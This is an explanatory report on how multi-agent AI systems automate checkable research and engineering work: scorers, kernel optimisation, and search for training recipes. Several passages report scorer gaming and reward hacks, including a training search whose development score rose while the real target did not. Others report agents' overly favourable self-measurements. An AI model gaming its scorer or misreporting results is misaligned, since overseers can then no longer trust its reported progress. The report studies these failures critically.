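# How far multi-agent AI systems can automate research and engineering tasks whose results can be checked

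## What makes a task checkable, and how agents are combined

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a code editor and a terminal, towards a goal. A multi-agent system puts several agents on one problem. Since 2023, researchers have applied such systems and their simpler forerunners to technical work whose results a computer can check, such as writing faster code for graphics chips, writing proofs that software can verify, and translating a large program from one programming language into another. A model can fail on most attempts at this work and still be useful if a reliable test identifies the attempt that succeeded.

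A scorer is the program or procedure that tests a candidate solution and returns a pass or a number (papers also call it a verifier or evaluator). A task is checkable when a scorer can judge a result with far less work than it takes to produce one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of Sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. A new diet is much harder to check than to propose, since anyone can describe one in a sentence but testing it would take years.

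People can also make a task checkable by preparing an answer key or tests for it. An answer key lets people check the answer to a competition problem by comparing two numbers, and a thorough set of test cases lets them check code without reading it. Whoever writes the key or the tests then takes on the work of judging.

Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that people have proposed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei notes, benchmarks that are hard to check tend not to become popular, so the record contains few cases that could count against the law. The law still has a plausible mechanism, since fast and reliable checks allow many informative attempts, both during training and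 when a trained model searches for a solution.

### Four properties of a scorer

A scorer's usefulness depends on how much each check costs, how long it takes, how much the score varies across repeated checks of the same candidate, and how closely the score tracks the real goal.

Slow checks often need a lot of computing power too, but when they don't, a search can make up for the slowness by running many at once. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) planned for checks that can take minutes. They typically ran 150 evaluators in parallel on ordinary processors, few enough to fit on five servers, so the wait for any single check mattered little. This would be impractical if each check needed a thousand GPUs for a day.

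Measurement noise causes problems when a search selects the best-scoring result. If a hundred programs are equally fast and each timing has a typical random error of 2%, the apparent winner will look about 5% faster than it is by chance, and a search that keeps the fastest program will select it. Timing every program many times reduces the error but makes each check take longer.

Repeating a measurement does not correct a score that measures the wrong thing. An extensive search may then find candidates that raise the score without achieving what it was meant to measure, which is called scorer gaming. Wei's list of desirable properties includes "low noise", by which he means that the check correlates tightly with true quality. This definition combines random error with measuring the wrong thing, although the two problems need different remedies.

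*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks scorers by how trustworthy they are. Proof checkers rank highest because they accept nothing false. Tests, compilers and benchmarks come next, as they are reliable but incomplete. Learned judges, such as a second language model that grades the answer, rank below them, and a model's confidence in its own output ranks lowest. Chen and colleagues observe that systems improve most where the scorer ranks high, but they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

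### Five tasks compared

The table gives rough orders of magnitude for five kinds of work on each of the four properties. Individual cases can differ a good deal.

| Task | Cost per check | Speed | Noise | Does the score track the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel | A short run on the target chip | Seconds to minutes | Small; timings jitter | Closely, if the test inputs resemble real use |
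| Formal proof | Processor time | Seconds to minutes | None | Exactly, for the statement as formalised |
| Port of a program with a test suite | Processor time for the whole suite | Minutes | Low, apart from unstable tests | Well where the tests reach |
| Training recipe | A training run | Hours to weeks | High; random starting conditions shift results | Uncertain; small runs stand in for large ones |
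| Open research question | New experiments and expert judgement | Months to years | High; experts disagree | No agreed score |

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU or similar chip, such as attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. A scorer compares the kernel's output with that of a slow but trusted version, then times the run. Since speed is the engineer's goal, the score measures that goal almost directly.

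For a formal proof, the scorer is a proof assistant, software such as Lean that accepts a proof only when every step follows from explicit rules. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main bottleneck as an earlier step, translating informal mathematics into formal statements with the right definitions. A proof assistant will accept a correct proof of a badly translated theorem, and it does not check whether the theorem was worth proving.

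When a program is ported to another language, the old version supplies a standard of correct behaviour. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) set agents to port the version-control program Git to Zig and the library libexpat to assembly code. But a test suite covers only the behaviour somebody thought to test, so a port can pass and still mishandle everything else.

Training recipes (the choice of data, settings and methods for training a model) are more expensive to check, and the results are less certain. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, an autonomous system that spent several weeks adjusting the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model. Partway through, candidates kept setting records on the system's development metric while performance on the external target did not improve. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat a high development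 score as evidence against a candidate. It could do this only because it had a second, independent measure.

Open research questions often lack even one trustworthy measure. Beneventano and colleagues point out that in biology and medicine, the decisive test is a laboratory experiment or clinical study, which takes place outside the software. Some hypotheses in BioDSA-1K, a benchmark of biomedical data analysis that they discuss, cannot be settled from the available data, and the correct answer is to say so. They conclude that how much autonomy a research system can safely have depends on the strength and cost of its scorer, and does not grow with the number of agents.

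### The propose-and-score loop

Nearly all the systems that work on checkable tasks share one loop, and FunSearch, the program that Romera-Paredes and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, shows it in its simplest form. One of their problems was the cap set problem: in a grid with three positions along each dimension, find the largest set of points with no three in a line. The researchers wrote a routine that adds points one at a time in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. They left a single part for the language model to write, the function that gives each point its priority. The first version gave every point the same priority. FunSearch then went round these steps:

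1. Propose. It picked two earlier programs, favouring high scores, placed them in a prompt in order of score, and asked the model for the next version.
2. Run. It executed the new program within limits on time and memory.
3. Score. It measured the size of the resulting set.
4. Keep. It stored valid programs with their scores and threw out those that crashed or broke the rules.
5. Repeat, for about a million samples in all.

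The search produced a program that builds a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any such set known before. The result would hold even if most of the million proposals were worthless, because anyone can count the points and check that no three lie on a line.

Cap sets suit the loop partly because they can be scored by size. A set of 500 points beats one of 490, so the search can be guided by small improvements, which a pass-or-fail result wouldn't reveal. Researchers who work on proofs have found ways around this problem. Beneventano and colleagues describe APOLLO, a system that splits a failed proof into smaller lemmas and repairs them one by one using the compiler's error messages.

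The scoring step also has to bring in information from outside the model. Chen and colleagues report on the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of change between rounds fell by 55%, and the changes were mostly rewording. A single verification step in the third round was enough to restart progress.

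### Four ways to combine agents

The loop does not specify how many agents run it or what they pass to each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent system by its agents, their shared environment, the communication links between them, and the policy that directs them. Most of the published work on systems with a scorer uses one of four arrangements.

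The simplest way to combine agents is to have N of them work on the same task in isolation and use a scorer to pick the best result, a method called best-of-N. The independent systems that Kim and colleagues tested have no such scorer. Their final step joins the agents' outputs without comparing them, so findings about that design do not carry over directly to tasks where a scorer chooses the result.

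In a flat team, the agents share notes or results, with no manager and no assigned roles. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each agent its own workspace and the team a shared forum where any member could post or read at any time. The team's score was that of its best submission, so the agents never had to agree. Kim and colleagues' decentralised agents, by contrast, debated in rounds until they reached a consensus.

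In a managed team, one agent assigns the work. In the managed version that Wang and colleagues built for comparison, workers report to the manager and don't exchange messages with one another. Zhang and colleagues also keep their workers apart, but ordinary software around the agents stores all the candidates and measured outcomes. Each round, it gives the manager a fresh summary and gives each worker only an assignment, its own best program so far and brief feedback. Every agent starts each round with no memory of earlier conversations. This design is meant to keep long histories from filling the agents' working context and to stop several workers from building the same thing.

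Evolutionary search puts the emphasis on programs rather than agents. A model repeatedly alters the best programs so far, and the system scores the variants and keeps the good ones. The population can easily fill up with near-copies of one early success. To guard against this, FunSearch divided its programs into separate groups, called islands. It periodically emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a strong program from a surviving island. Zhang and colleagues address the same problem inside a managed team by letting a worker keep improving a program that trails the overall best.

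Communication between agents adds model calls. If each of n agents takes k steps, independent work needs roughly n × k calls. Holding d rounds of debate multiplies that by d, and a manager agent that runs r rounds multiplies it by r and adds calls of its own. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the overhead compared with a single agent was 58% for independent agents, 263% for decentralised teams, 285% for managed teams, and 515% for a hybrid with both a manager and direct contact between workers. These arrangements can also be nested. Wang and colleagues split 100 agents into ten separate flat teams of ten and keep the best team's result.

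The main change since FunSearch, published in December 2023, is how much work goes into each candidate. FunSearch used a model called Codey to write functions. The model never ran any code; the surrounding search program did all the testing and record-keeping. AlphaEvolve, Google's 2025 system, still produced each candidate with one or a few model calls. By 2026, coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code had taken over much of the experimental work. They read the existing code, try an idea, run the tests and revise, often over many steps, before submitting a candidate. Wang and colleagues let each agent work for 12 hours. Zhang and colleagues ran teams on budgets of up to a billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and a single long run cost hundreds to thousands of dollars.

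### Efficiency, peak capability and effective compute

Much of the work these systems do well is work on AI itself, so it matters whether that work improves efficiency or peak capability. Efficiency is higher when a given level of performance takes less compute or money. Peak capability is the best performance any system reaches, regardless of the compute or money used. Effective compute connects the two. It is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year.

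Efficiency can rise without any change in peak capability, as an invented example shows. In the base year, a laboratory uses 100 units of compute to train a model that scores 60% on some test, the best score anywhere. A year later, better algorithms reach the same 60% with 25 units. Efficiency has risen fourfold, but peak capability has not changed. Meanwhile, the laboratory has doubled its hardware to 200 units, so its effective compute is 200 × 4 = 800 base-year units. Peak capability rises only when the laboratory uses all of that compute on one model, which should score what an 800-unit model would have scored in the base year, perhaps 75%. The calculation assumes that an efficiency gain measured on a run of 25 units still holds on a run of 200, which may not be true.

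Work on efficiency is among the easiest AI research to score. Inference optimisation, for example, aims to make a trained model answer faster or at lower cost without making its answers worse. The model's existing answers serve as the reference, and its speed and electricity use can be measured directly. Claims about peak capability are harder to check, because the final check requires a full-sized training run followed by tests of abilities that no earlier system had. If agents do best where checks are quick, inexpensive and accurate, their first large contribution to AI research should be to efficiency. Whether they also contribute to capability depends on how easily laboratories can use the savings to build stronger models.

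That question bears on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which then speed it up further. Chen and colleagues call this process open-ended only when systems also rewrite their own standard of improvement. Nearly all the papers in their survey describe the more modest case of improvement against a fixed outside scorer. Under the broader definition, even a faster kernel can count if it shortens the training of the model that will write the next kernel.

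## Experiments on making AI models train and run faster

A large language model answers a prompt in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the model.

During decode, the chip often spends most of its time waiting for memory. If a hypothetical model has 10 billion weights (the numbers it learned in training) of two bytes each, a chip that reads 2 terabytes a second from its main memory takes 10 milliseconds to read them all once. A single user therefore can't get more than 100 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. The usual remedy is batching. If the chip works on 50 users' answers in the same pass, it reads the weights once for all of them, and the total can approach 5,000 tokens a second. Larger batches stop helping once the arithmetic,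 or reading each user's own stored data, takes longer than reading the weights. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) models a batch's running time as the sum of the times for its matrix multiplications, its attention and its remaining operations. This running time rises in steps because chips process matrices in fixed-size tiles, and a partly filled tile takes about as long as a full one.

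Attention has its own memory problem, because a prompt of N tokens produces an N × N table of scores, one for each pair of tokens. For 32,768 tokens that is over a billion scores, or about 2 gigabytes at two bytes each, and each of a model's many attention heads needs its own table. A simple program writes the table to main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention, a family of kernels that began in 2022, computes the table in small tiles and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table. With long prompts, arithmetic then limits the speed instead of memory.

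During decode, a model has to read the stored data of all earlier tokens for every new one. *K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) lists what limits several kernels that companies use to serve models. Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same stored data, is limited by memory in decode, so a good kernel loads the shared data once and uses it for every head in the group. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them, 8 out of 256 in the DeepSeek-V3 design that Cao and colleagues tested. This saves arithmetic but makes the work uneven, because some experts receive many tokens and others none. The kernel also has to collect each expert's tokens from scattered places in memory.

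### What a kernel optimiser may change

A kernel optimiser has to preserve the result to within a small numerical tolerance. It can change the order of the calculations, the size of the tiles, which data stay in fast memory and how the chip's processors divide the work. It can also merge several operations into one kernel. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) includes a task that combines a matrix multiplication with the step that adds up results from several GPUs, so that calculation and communication overlap.

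Researchers sometimes restrict these choices to make errors less likely. *Sequence-Aware Split Heuristic to Mitigate SM Underutilization in FlashAttention-3 Low-Head-Count Decoding* (2026) describes a search for ways to speed up replies to single short prompts on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. These prompts give the chip so little work that many of its processors are idle and the time needed to start each kernel becomes significant. The search could change three scheduling settings, while the inputs and the rules about which tokens attend to which stayed fixed.

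*AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the full loop by which a coding agent found a change to an attention kernel for NVIDIA's newer B200 chip. The change concerns registers, the small and very fast storage next to the arithmetic units. Each processor on the chip has a fixed total of 2,048 registers to divide among groups of threads called warps.

1. Profile. The agent measured where its current kernel, version 32, lost time. The kernel gave 192 registers to each of the 8 warps that turned scores into weights, 80 to each of the 4 that corrected the running totals, and 48 to each of the remaining 4. The correcting warps were running out and moving values to slower memory, while the first 8 had registers to spare.
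2. Propose. The agent changed the allocation to 184, 88 and 56, which again adds up to 2,048.
3. Compile. The compiler turned the edited code into a program for the chip. If this step fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again.
4. Test correctness. The scorer compared the kernel's output with that of a reference program. A wrong output scores zero regardless of speed.
5. Time. The new version was 2.1% faster when every token could attend to every other. It made no measurable difference to causal attention, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.
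6. Keep. The system saves a version only if it is correct and at least as fast as the best so far. This one became version 33.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can apply this kind of loop to entire codebases, whereas FunSearch wrote single functions. The user describes the problem and supplies a starting program, which *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) says is typically a naive solution. The user usually also supplies the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

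The search then runs much as it did in FunSearch. AlphaEvolve also uses islands to preserve variety. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) notes that it can instead use MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs by traits such as length and complexity and keeps the best of each kind. Two versions of Google's Gemini model write the candidates. The faster, Flash, supplies a wide range of ideas, and the stronger, Pro, supplies more considered suggestions.

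Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports speedups in the company's own systems. The AlphaEvolve system found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which made an important Gemini kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5% by editing low-level instructions that engineers usually leave to the compiler. Optimising a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

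AlphaEvolve also produced a new scheduling rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory, its spare processor capacity can go to waste, and VentureBeat explains that the rule is meant to reduce this waste. The rule had been in use for over a year when Google announced it, and it recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity on average. It is also short enough for engineers to read and debug. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Google checked that the circuit still worked, then added the change to a forthcoming version of its AI chip, the TPU.

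Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. For example, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, fewer than a method from 1969 needed. Other people can check this result, but Google's own account is the only evidence for the savings in data centres and training.

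Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. The system took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to discard from a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. It also reduced the extra data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage by 20%. Several outside companies reported gains too, including the payments company Klarna, which doubled the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality.

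The 2026 update lists only successes and omits the cost of the searches, the number of failed attempts and much of the human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before the system reliably moved towards valid solutions.

### Agents against expert kernels

Outsiders can learn more from experiments with public baselines. FlashAttention-4 and the attention kernels in NVIDIA's cuDNN library are hard to beat because both took months of manual work on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Chen, Ye and colleagues, at NVIDIA, gave an agent a week to beat them. Cao and colleagues tested a planned search against FlashInfer, another expert-written library, which companies use to serve language models. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) removed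 most of the specialised help and gave a general coding agent little more than a target.

| Experiment | Model | Hardware | Budget | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Search, by Cao and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | H100 and B200 | 120 tested programs per kernel | FlashInfer | 56% of the baseline's speed on average, over four kernels |
| AVO, by Chen, Ye and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | B200 | 7 days | cuDNN and FlashAttention-4 | Up to 3.5% and 10.5% faster on standard attention |
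| JustGoal, by Chen, Peng and colleagues | Mainly Claude Fable 5.1 | B200 | 24 hours per input shape | Fastest open-source library kernel | Faster on 8 of 10 operations, by 1.14 to 2.34 times |

K-Search addresses a weakness of ordinary evolutionary search, which can lose a good idea because the first program to try it has a bug, or because the idea helps only after a second change. Cao and colleagues had the language model maintain a tree of ideas, each with a priority between 0 and 1. The system takes the most promising idea and writes programs for it until seven in a row bring no improvement. The model then adds new ideas, revises the priorities and deletes unpromising ideas. On one attention kernel, it stopped using the splitting of a long text across processors as a starting point, then later added it to a stronger design. That branch produced the best kernel of the run, at the 102nd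 test.

With the same model and the same number of tests, K-Search scored 2.1 times as high as OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. K-Search averaged 56 points, where 100 meant matching FlashInfer. Its largest gain was on mixture-of-experts layers, where it scored 14.3 times as high as OpenEvolve, which scored only 3. K-Search beat the human-designed entries on one task, a public competition to speed up an operation from protein-structure prediction. After 300 tests, its kernel took 1,030 microseconds, compared with 1,074 for the best competition entry.

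AVO gives the agent much more freedom. One coding agent chooses which earlier version to build on, reads the chip's documentation, writes and profiles code, and decides when to test. A supervising process steps in if the agent gets stuck. In seven days the agent tried over 500 ideas and saved 40 versions. Progress came in jumps. The largest gain, 8.1% on non-causal attention, came from removing a check at every step for whether the kernel's running totals needed rescaling. The check forced threads to wait for each other. The new version always rescales, multiplying by 1 when nothing needs to change.

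On causal attention, AVO was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN at every prompt length tested. On non-causal attention, it was 1.8% to 2.4% faster with long prompts, and on short ones any difference was within measurement noise. The agent developed the kernel on the same set-ups that the researchers used for the final timing, so the kernel could have been overfitted to them. This is less likely because the agent also adapted the kernel to grouped-query attention in about 30 minutes, and the adapted version was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN. Chen, Peng and colleagues later timed AVO's published kernels and found them 1.18 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 on average. This supports NVIDIA's ranking of AVO above FlashAttention-4, although the lead is larger than NVIDIA claimed, probably because the timing conditions differed.

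AVO's gains were larger on kernels that engineers had presumably optimized less. In one configuration of GatedDeltaNet, an alternative to standard attention that requires less computation, AVO's kernel was 4.1 times as fast as the expert library's. Chen, Ye and colleagues also compared AVO with three evolutionary systems, including K-Search, on an H100 with equal running time. AVO outperformed the best of them by about 31%, which suggests that letting the agent test and revise its own work improves results considerably.

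JustGoal prompted the agent to measure an existing kernel and then write one at least 1.2 times as fast, from scratch and without reading the original code. The agent received no scorer or documentation, so it had to build its own tests. The prompt's only technical advice was how to choose a tolerance for numerical errors. The researchers re-tested and timed the finished kernels separately. Flaws in published kernel benchmarks have shown that such checks are necessary.

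One run, on long sequences in GatedDeltaNet, took 8.9 hours. The agent's first kernel, written in the high-level language Triton, took 302 microseconds, compared with 125 for the reference. The agent worked out that Triton could not get below about 146, switched to hand-written CUDA (NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs), and reached 154. It then concluded that this approach was also close to a memory limit and rewrote the core of the kernel for the B200's newest arithmetic units. The rewrite was slower at first, at 235 microseconds, but it overtook the reference two hours later and finished at about 96. A search that keeps only changes with an immediate gain would have abandoned the rewrite.

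The claim that JustGoal beats expert kernels needs qualification. On the forward pass of standard attention, its kernels ran at only 0.77 times the speed of FlashAttention-4. Its best result, 2.34 times the library's speed on GatedDeltaNet, depends on one short sequence where it was 11 times as fast. It averaged about 1.08 times the library's speed on the other two sequences. Each kernel also handles only one input shape, meaning a specific batch size, prompt length and so on. In a smaller test on four operations, the agent's single-shape kernels averaged 1.18 times the speed of the reference. When the agent had to cover every shape in an operation's benchmark in one session, the average fell to 0.71. A specialised system called KDA-0.5 reached 0.97 on the same broad task, so expert-built tooling still helped there. Three of the four references in this test were kernels that agents had written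 for a competition.

The agents' own measurements were often too favourable. One session mistook a timer's milliseconds for microseconds. In the independent re-test, all 12 of Fable 5.1's single-shape kernels for the four main operations passed, but only 22 of the 26 kernels for the other seven operations did.

K-Search's kernels were about half as fast as the expert library, and a few months later JustGoal's beat the libraries on most operations. The two had very different budgets, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models. JustGoal provides more direct evidence by testing three models with the same prompt, 24-hour limit and 12 shapes. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.51 times the speed of the reference, Opus 5 averaged 0.67, and Fable 5.1 averaged 1.18. Each model had only one session per shape, so luck may have affected individual results, but the overall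 rise is large.

### Prior knowledge and search

An agent that improves a kernel over many rounds may be learning from the results or working through tricks it already knew. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, tried to distinguish these two explanations. They point out that a language model's weights stay fixed during a run, so results can affect it only through the text it reads. A classical optimiser starts with no knowledge of the task but updates its internal state after every trial.

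The first experiments used problems where prior knowledge could hardly help. Language models had 50 trials to find the lowest value of an unknown function, and saw only the points they had tried and the resulting scores. The models tended to stay close to their best point so far. This worked on functions with many good solutions, where they beat a classical method called CMA-ES on 82 of 100 problems on average. On problems from physics, where the best solution was isolated and finding it required exploration, CMA-ES won 60 to 40.

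Redko and colleagues then asked models to optimise the same calculations in CUDA, which is common in public code, and in TVM IR, a much rarer compiler language. Each agent had up to five rounds of feedback. On one set of kernels with small inputs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share of correct programs rose from 35% to 56% in CUDA but fell from 77% to 49% in TVM IR. Saving earlier correct versions would prevent the drop, but most of the extra rounds would still be wasted.

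The language models also did worse on unusual input sizes. At standard sizes, those working in TVM IR roughly matched MetaSchedule, a classical search tool, but at small sizes MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65% to 71% of cases. In a separate test with CUDA, models chose much the same settings whatever size the researchers specified. Three settings accounted for up to 78% of the matrix-multiplication kernels, and a poorly suited setting made a kernel run up to 1.76 times slower than it did with the best one.

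These results come from open-weight models on an older chip, with far fewer rounds than AVO or JustGoal allowed. The two languages also differed in more than familiarity, since the TVM IR task began with a working program and the CUDA task with a translation. So the results don't show that today's strongest agents fail to learn from feedback, and JustGoal suggests that they do learn from it. On three test shapes, Chen, Peng and colleagues found that telling the agent to use NVIDIA's profiler improved every result, in one case from 1.32 to 1.65 times the reference speed. Giving it a link to a library of kernel knowledge had no consistent benefit. Measurements therefore helped more than background knowledge, at least for a model that probably already knew a lot about CUDA.

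The two studies agree more closely on input sizes. JustGoal's agent did well when it could tailor a kernel to one shape and much worse when it had to handle every shape. Chen, Peng and colleagues suspect that the model struggles to group shapes by what they need, but they have not tested this. Until agents get better at this, anyone who wants the best kernel for every shape needs a separate run and check for each one.

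### From a faster kernel to a faster system

A faster kernel speeds up only its own share of the work. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole. If a part takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times as fast. Suppose attention takes 30% of the time and its speed doubles. The other 70% is unchanged and attention now takes 15%, so the total falls to 85% of what it was. The whole system is 1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18 times as fast, a gain of about 18%. Doubling the speed of attention again adds only about another 10%. Even if attention took no time at all, the system would be just 43% faster than at the start.

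Google's Gemini figures fit this pattern. A 23% faster kernel reduced training time by 1%, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of that time, and no further improvement to it could save more than about 5% in total. If attention takes 30% of the time, AVO's best gain of 3.5% over cuDNN makes the whole system about 1% faster. A gain of that size is valuable to a company that spends billions on computing, but it would do little to speed up AI research. The scheduling rule in Google's data centres saves a smaller percentage than the kernels do, but across the whole fleet.

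Larger gains require improvements to most of the program. Klarna's doubled training speed is one example, although the company benefits from reporting success and the announcement doesn't include how efficient the code was beforehand. Anthropic reports a larger speedup in its own test, in which Claude models speed up code for training a model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

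If the 52-fold speedup covers the whole program, Amdahl's law implies that the parts Claude left alone took less than 2% of the original running time. The starting code must have been very inefficient, so the test is a poor guide to how much faster a well-tuned training system could become. The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold still suggests that the models have become much better at finding and removing waste. The value of this to an AI company depends on how much waste remains in its code.

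## Experiments on searching for better designs and training recipes

A company that has removed most of the waste from its training code can still save compute by changing the model or the way it learns. An agent looking for such changes has many more options than one optimising kernels, because it doesn't have to reproduce the output of a reference program. It can change the number of layers, the operations inside each layer, the training data, and the optimiser, which is the rule that updates the weights after each batch of text. These choices also affect one another, and just twenty optional changes allow about a million combinations.

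Testing a training recipe also takes longer than testing ordinary software. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a coding agent to speed up Liquid, the company's template software. Simon Willison reports that Liquid became 53% faster after about 120 automated experiments, in which a script ran the test suite and timed each version. The full test of a training recipe is to train the intended model with it. If each run took two weeks, 120 experiments in a row would take more than four years. Researchers therefore use a faster substitute, such as five minutes of training on a small model or, for a physical device, a simulation. They still have to check whether improvements on the substitute carry over to the full model or the real device.

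### Autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program of about 630 lines built on nanochat, his code for training small language models. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* describes its three main files, one that stays fixed, one with the training code that the agent edits, and one with a person's instructions on how to do the research. The agent changes the code, trains a model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, checks the score, and keeps or discards the change. It runs about 100 experiments a night.

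The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text it did not train on. A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits, so lower is better. In one overnight session, the score fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697. The agent's successful changes included halving the batch size, adding a ninth layer to the original eight, and adjusting the weights' initial values and how strongly training shrinks them.

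Because training has a fixed time limit of five minutes, the agent can improve the score either by making the model learn more from each example or by getting through more examples. The best recipe therefore depends on the chip, and scores from different chips are not comparable.

adlrocha notes in *Auto-research* that some improvements from one session did not appear in the next, and that Karpathy called the results "fragile". Scoring hundreds of experiments on the same validation text can also overfit the recipe to that text. Testing on text the agent never used to choose between recipes would reveal this.

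Karpathy suggested that many people's agents should work on the problem together, and the autoresearch@home project now does this. Volunteers supply GPUs. Each agent reads the current best recipe and the record of earlier successes and failures, tries a change, and publishes the result. A recipe that sets a new best score becomes the starting point for everyone. BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* reports 81 agents and 2,300 experiments. At five minutes each, the experiments would occupy a single GPU for only about eight days. Nobody has tested the more than 1,000 ideas the agents also proposed about which training data to use and in what order.

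### Recursive's result on the same task

The community's best recipe was a much harder target for later systems than the result of Karpathy's single night of work. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the company's automated system beat the community's recipe, with 0.9109 bits per byte against 0.9372, a 2.8% reduction. Recursive's recipe also reached the score of Karpathy's overnight run about 1.3 times as fast as the community's recipe did.

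Recursive took some care over the comparison. Its system searched on H100 GPUs, so the company moved the finished recipe to a B200 to match the public results. It also removed what it calls minor reward hacks from the community's recipe and averaged that recipe's score over ten random starting points. But Recursive ran the comparison itself and decided which parts of the community's recipe counted as hacks. Outsiders can check Recursive's recipe using files the company released from its runs, but they can't tell how much compute the search used by rerunning the final recipe.

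In a second test, Recursive's system started from a plain, untuned model and improved it from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best. Recursive concedes that the training data for the language models behind its system may have included many of the public techniques, so the result does not prove that the system discovered them independently. The largest gains in the main run included a richer way for the model to store information about the last few tokens. The rest came from many smaller changes, including changes to attention, the optimiser and compiler settings.

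Recursive also claims a record on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a set quality as fast as possible. Its system cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. A year earlier, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that the best models of the time struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements, even with detailed hints. Because the improvements were already known, a lack of good ideas doesn't explain that failure.

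### AlphaLab

AlphaLab's headline results come from much easier comparisons. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the bank Morgan Stanley that starts with a dataset and a goal in plain language. One agent explores the data and reads published work. Three others then build the scorer. One writes it, another looks for errors such as test data leaking into training, and the third tests it. A manager agent then proposes experiments, and worker agents run them on four H100s. The manager records what worked and what failed in a shared document called the playbook.

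Each campaign ran up to 50 experiments, took 12 to 48 hours, and cost about $150 to $200 in model calls, not including GPU costs. The table shows the headline comparisons alongside harder ones from the same paper.

| Task | Headline result | Harder comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | 4.4 times as fast on average as PyTorch's automatic compiler | 0.05 to 0.73 times the speed of NVIDIA's cuDNN library on convolutions |
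| Training a small language model | 22% lower loss than a recipe from a single model call | 2.5% lower, on average over five runs, than a simple loop like autoresearch |
| Traffic forecasts | 23–25% lower error than repeating last week's value | 11–14% lower than the best published figure, from a different test protocol |

The kernel average comes from GPT-5.2, which produced correct kernels for 110 of 119 tasks. The compiler in PyTorch, the standard library for training neural networks, is a reasonable default but a weaker baseline than hand-tuned expert code. A few tasks with very wasteful standard programs also raise the average. In one, the standard program builds a large matrix that is almost entirely zeros and then multiplies it in full. AlphaLab's kernel skipped this step and ran 10 to 68 times as fast. The playbook advised against attempting convolutions, which experts have already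 tuned.

The 22% figure for model training has the weakest baseline of the three, a recipe from one call to GPT-5.2 with one retry. Hogan and colleagues describe this baseline as a lower bound. They also built a loop modelled on autoresearch and gave it the same model and the same limit of 50 experiments as AlphaLab. The loop scored 1.020 bits per byte (lower is better) at about a third of AlphaLab's cost in model calls. AlphaLab's five runs ranged from 0.964 to 1.020, so its worst run only tied with the loop. The paper gives a single score for the loop, and another run might have done better or worse.

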